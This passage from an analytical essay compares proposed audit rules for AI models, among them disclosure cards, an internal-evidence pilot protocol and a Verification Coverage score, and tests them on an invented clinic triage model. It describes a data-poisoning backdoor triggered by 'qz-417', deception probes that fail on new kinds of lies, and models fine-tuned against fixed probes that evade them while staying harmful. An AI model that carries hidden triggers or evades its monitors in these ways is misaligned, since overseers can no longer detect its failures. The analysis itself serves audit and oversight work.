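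### Disclosure of access and methods

Casper and colleagues also want audit reports to state what access the auditors had and which methods they used. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) turn this into a template covering who the auditors are, what they evaluated and how, their access and resources, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the work. They scored 20 reports on advanced general models and found that 13 gave no information about access and resources, and none gave a full account.

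Disclosure helps a buyer judge whether an audit could have found faults, though it does not find them itself. A developer could easily meet a disclosure rule with a poor audit. Staufer and colleagues score openness rather than quality, so a report that admits it had no independent review and justifies the omission gets full marks for that item. The rule would improve safety only if hospitals or insurers refused products with weak audits.

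### Voluntary pilots and the P1–P6 protocol

Voluntary pilots are Seth and Sankarapu's own preference, and their protocol has six elements.

| Element | Specification |
|---|---|
| P1: claim | "The model reliably Φ in context C", where the verifier can decide whether Φ holds on test data the verifier controls |
| P2: evidence | A linear probe, a patching experiment and a comparison before and after training, alongside ordinary refusal rates |
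| P3: floors | Probe AUROC of at least 0.95; ablation effect of at least 1.5 standard deviations; before-and-after difference above zero |
| P4: enclave | The verifier reruns the developer's published code while the weights stay sealed |
| P5: compute | A limit fixed in advance, such as one day on an H100 |
| P6: publication | The verifier reports the result even if the evidence does not reproduce |

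The example is a model that reliably refuses to give detailed help with biological weapons. The probe predicts whether a prompt asks for such help. The patching experiment identifies components whose removal makes the model refuse less often. The comparison shows that the relevant direction or circuit emerged during safety training.

Scoring a model's answers on a test set can't establish whether it has a hidden objective, so P1 appears to exclude claims that a model has no such objective. Seth and Sankarapu consider internal evidence most necessary for claims of this kind, which makes P1 narrower than the argument behind the pilot. The pilot could still show whether outsiders can reproduce internal findings.

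#### What the floors measure

The AUROC floor draws on the scores of the deception probes that Seth and Sankarapu cite. Gupta and colleagues tested two probes from the same research on specially designed honest text, and the probes wrongly flagged some of it as deceptive. In Goyal and colleagues' study, probes with full access and the most data averaged 0.99 on the type of lie they were trained on, but only 0.67 on new types. Whoever chooses the test scenarios therefore largely decides whether a probe passes. The protocol sensibly gives the verifier control of the test data and has the verifier or another independent body set the floors.

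The ablation floor depends on how much the refusal rate normally varies. Suppose a model refuses 96% of harmful requests on average, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points between test batches. An ablation that lowers the rate to 93% would pass. If the standard deviation were 0.4 points, a drop to 95.4% would also pass, although such a small change is weak evidence of how the model refuses. Requiring a minimum drop in percentage points would be more informative.

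According to *Double Blind Evals* (2026), an enclave can issue a signed fingerprint of the software it is running, which each party can check without relying on a central authority. The parties still have to inspect or trust that software, because malicious code could copy data out of the enclave. The fingerprint also can't show that the test was good.

#### Running the protocol on a specialist

Seth and Sankarapu think enclaves can already handle probes and smaller patching experiments on models with 7 to 70 billion weights. Full patching on models with 405 billion or more is not yet practical, and developers may not want to share the base weights needed for the comparison. Neither obstacle applies to a specialist made from a small open-weight model. By the earlier estimates, running the probe and patching on a 7-billion-weight specialist and its base model would take under five GPU-hours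 in total, well within the one-day limit.

The protocol is thus easiest to run on small specialist models, which its designers think need it less. These models would still be good for testing whether the evidence is reproducible, because researchers could plant flaws in them and repeat the pilot easily.

However, the before-and-after test would need to change for safety behaviour inherited from the base model, such as a triage model's refusals. If fine-tuning preserved those refusals perfectly, the difference would be zero and the specialist would fail. The test should instead check that fine-tuning removed little of the inherited behaviour.

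Regulators also learn little from a voluntary pilot about vendors who don't take part, and those who do can choose a claim they expect to pass.

### Verification Coverage

Konrad and colleagues would assess the deployment instead of the model's internals. Their proposed measure, Verification Coverage, has six components, each scored 1 if it is present and adequately documented and 0 otherwise. The table applies it to an invented clinic.

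| Component | What the clinic can show | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Domain coverage | 97% of messages fall within the approved use | 1 |
| Verifier strength | Nurses check all flagged messages and a sample of the others | 1 |
| Monitoring maturity | No statistically valid plan for detecting later failures | 0 |
| Accountability clarity | A named medical director is responsible | 1 |
| Contestability | Patients can ask for reasons and a nurse's review | 1 |
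| Revocation readiness | A set miss rate leads the director to switch the model off | 1 |

The result is the lowest score:

VC = min(v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅, v₆) = 0

The clinic therefore can't use the model until it has a monitoring plan. An average of 5/6 would have hidden the gap, so Konrad and colleagues allow a weighted score only alongside the full profile. Judging by the FDA review they cite, about nine in ten AI medical devices would fall short of the rule on monitoring.

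*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) defends a similar minimum rule for audits by arguing that an adversary needs only one weak point, such as a compromised auditor or altered evidence. But it warns that redefining the grades on one scale can change the result even if the audit stays the same. Konrad and colleagues have a version of this problem because they rate American medical regulation "medium" on contestability and revocation without saying whether medium counts as 0 or 1. Under a minimum rule, that choice decides the outcome.

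Konrad and colleagues treat internal evidence as one of four sources of evidence, not as a component. The other three are behavioural evaluation, independent review, and input from experts and the people affected. A probe could contribute to monitoring, but a clinic could monitor its model well without one, so a model with a backdoor could score 1 on every component. Konrad and colleagues say that passing only permits an institution to consider deployment. Several of the measures are documents, which may not reflect practice. For example, a clinic could write an excellent monitoring plan and not follow it.

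### One triage model under three rules

Suppose a vendor fine-tunes an open model with 7 billion weights on 100,000 patient messages, a fifth of them urgent. The resulting model has three faults the vendor doesn't know about. It relies on message length. It rates any message containing the string "qz-417" as routine, because someone slipped 60 such examples into the training file. And it misses many urgent messages in Spanish, which is rare in the file.

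| Rule | What the vendor submits | What counts as a pass | Faults likely to remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal evidence for high-risk uses, with P3's floors | Probe AUROC of 0.97; ablation that lowers sensitivity by 7.5 standard deviations; probe AUROC 0.04 higher than in the base model | All three results exceed the floors | All three |
| Right of access | Both sets of weights, the training file, and three weeks of access | The auditor signs a favourable opinion | Flaws inherited from the base model; anything the auditor overlooks |
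| Disclosure | A card stating that an auditor paid by the vendor sent 200 English messages over two days | Every field is complete | All three |

The vendor could pass under the first rule with evidence about the wrong property. If urgent messages are longer in both the training file and the test set, the probe may have learned to detect length. The ablated component may also encode length, and fine-tuning may have made length easier to decode. The three methods would then agree because they all rely on the same misleading data. A verifier could prevent this by balancing long and short messages within each category, but the model's ordinary sensitivity would then fall too, so the verifier could find the fault without a probe.

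Neither the trigger nor Spanish would come up if the vendor limited its claim to ordinary English messages.

The right of access does best here, mainly because of the training file. The auditor can compare message lengths and count the Spanish examples in minutes. To look for triggers, the auditor can list every string that appears only in messages labelled routine. For a string unrelated to urgency that appears in 60 messages, the chance of that is

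0.8⁶⁰ ≈ 0.0000015

Words such as "refill" may appear on the list for good reasons, but "qz-417" would look odd. Adding it to a few urgent messages would confirm the backdoor. The weights would matter more if the vendor had lost the file or someone had removed the poisoned examples from it.

The disclosure card finds nothing, but a careful buyer would see that nobody had tested Spanish or examined the training data.

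### Re-audit after an update

Any of these rules would also have to specify when an audit expires. Staufer and colleagues suggest that auditors state this in advance, for example by listing substantial fine-tuning or a new deployment context as grounds for a new evaluation. The triage vendor's audit might expire whenever the vendor changes the base model or retrains on new messages.

A model update can make a probe's alarm threshold unreliable while barely changing its AUROC. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes that detect harmful prompts to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then replaced the language model with an updated version, keeping the probe and threshold fixed. The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by half or more in one other. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.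 The AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, and none of the 18 probes counted as out of date under an existing set of AUROC-based criteria.

P3's AUROC floor would not catch an update that adds the same amount to every score. The AUROC stays the same, but more harmless messages cross the fixed threshold. At a clinic with 1,600 routine messages a day, the worst case would be about 242 false alarms instead of 16.

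The repair can take little work. In the nine comparisons from the first part of their study, Shire and Kim brought the false-positive rate back to its target by rescoring stored harmless prompts and resetting the threshold, with no new labels. A rule could require vendors to do the same after every update. Vendors would also need labelled urgent messages to check how many emergencies the alarm still detects at the new threshold.

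*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) describes a fuller re-audit of a safety classifier. After fine-tuning the classifier, the researchers refitted its probe using a new 300-label audit. They then checked whether the system's recall and rate of wrongful blocks were within five percentage points of their values at first deployment, which were 81% and 1.9%. That tolerance is reasonable for recall but generous for wrongful blocks, because the system could still pass if their rate more than tripled to 6.9%.

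Wu and Che's atlas could make repeat audits cheaper, because the auditor can reuse its feature descriptions for each new version of the model. But the auditor would still need to name and check features outside the atlas, where an unusual new fault would be most likely to appear.

### When a threshold becomes the target

Once a score decides whether a product can go on sale, developers have a reason to train for the score. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models to get better scores from a probe for harmfulness. When the probe stayed fixed, the models' activations moved to the harmless side of its boundary but the harmful behaviour continued. The paper calls this an instance of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people optimise for it.

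When the researchers kept updating the probe during training, the models did become less harmful, sometimes in unexpected ways. One model, when asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, treated "bomb" as a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. A triage model could similarly improve its score for missed emergencies by flagging nearly everyone, so the regulator would also need to check its false alarms.

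After models were trained with updated probes, a new probe could still detect the property about as well as one trained on the original model. A regulator could therefore publish its method and pass mark, keep the test messages secret, and train a new probe on each model it receives. The regulator should also test the models' outputs, which would have exposed the models that had only learned to satisfy the fixed probe.

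A vendor can also meet an AUROC floor without changing the model at all, if it controls the test set. Suppose a probe ranks urgent messages above difficult routine ones 85% of the time, and above trivial ones, such as "thanks, see you Tuesday", every time. On difficult messages alone, its AUROC is 0.85. If 70% of the routine test messages are trivial, it becomes

0.3 × 0.85 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.955

and the probe passes the 0.95 floor. A regulator can prevent this by fixing the mix of test messages itself and requiring a separate result for the difficult ones.
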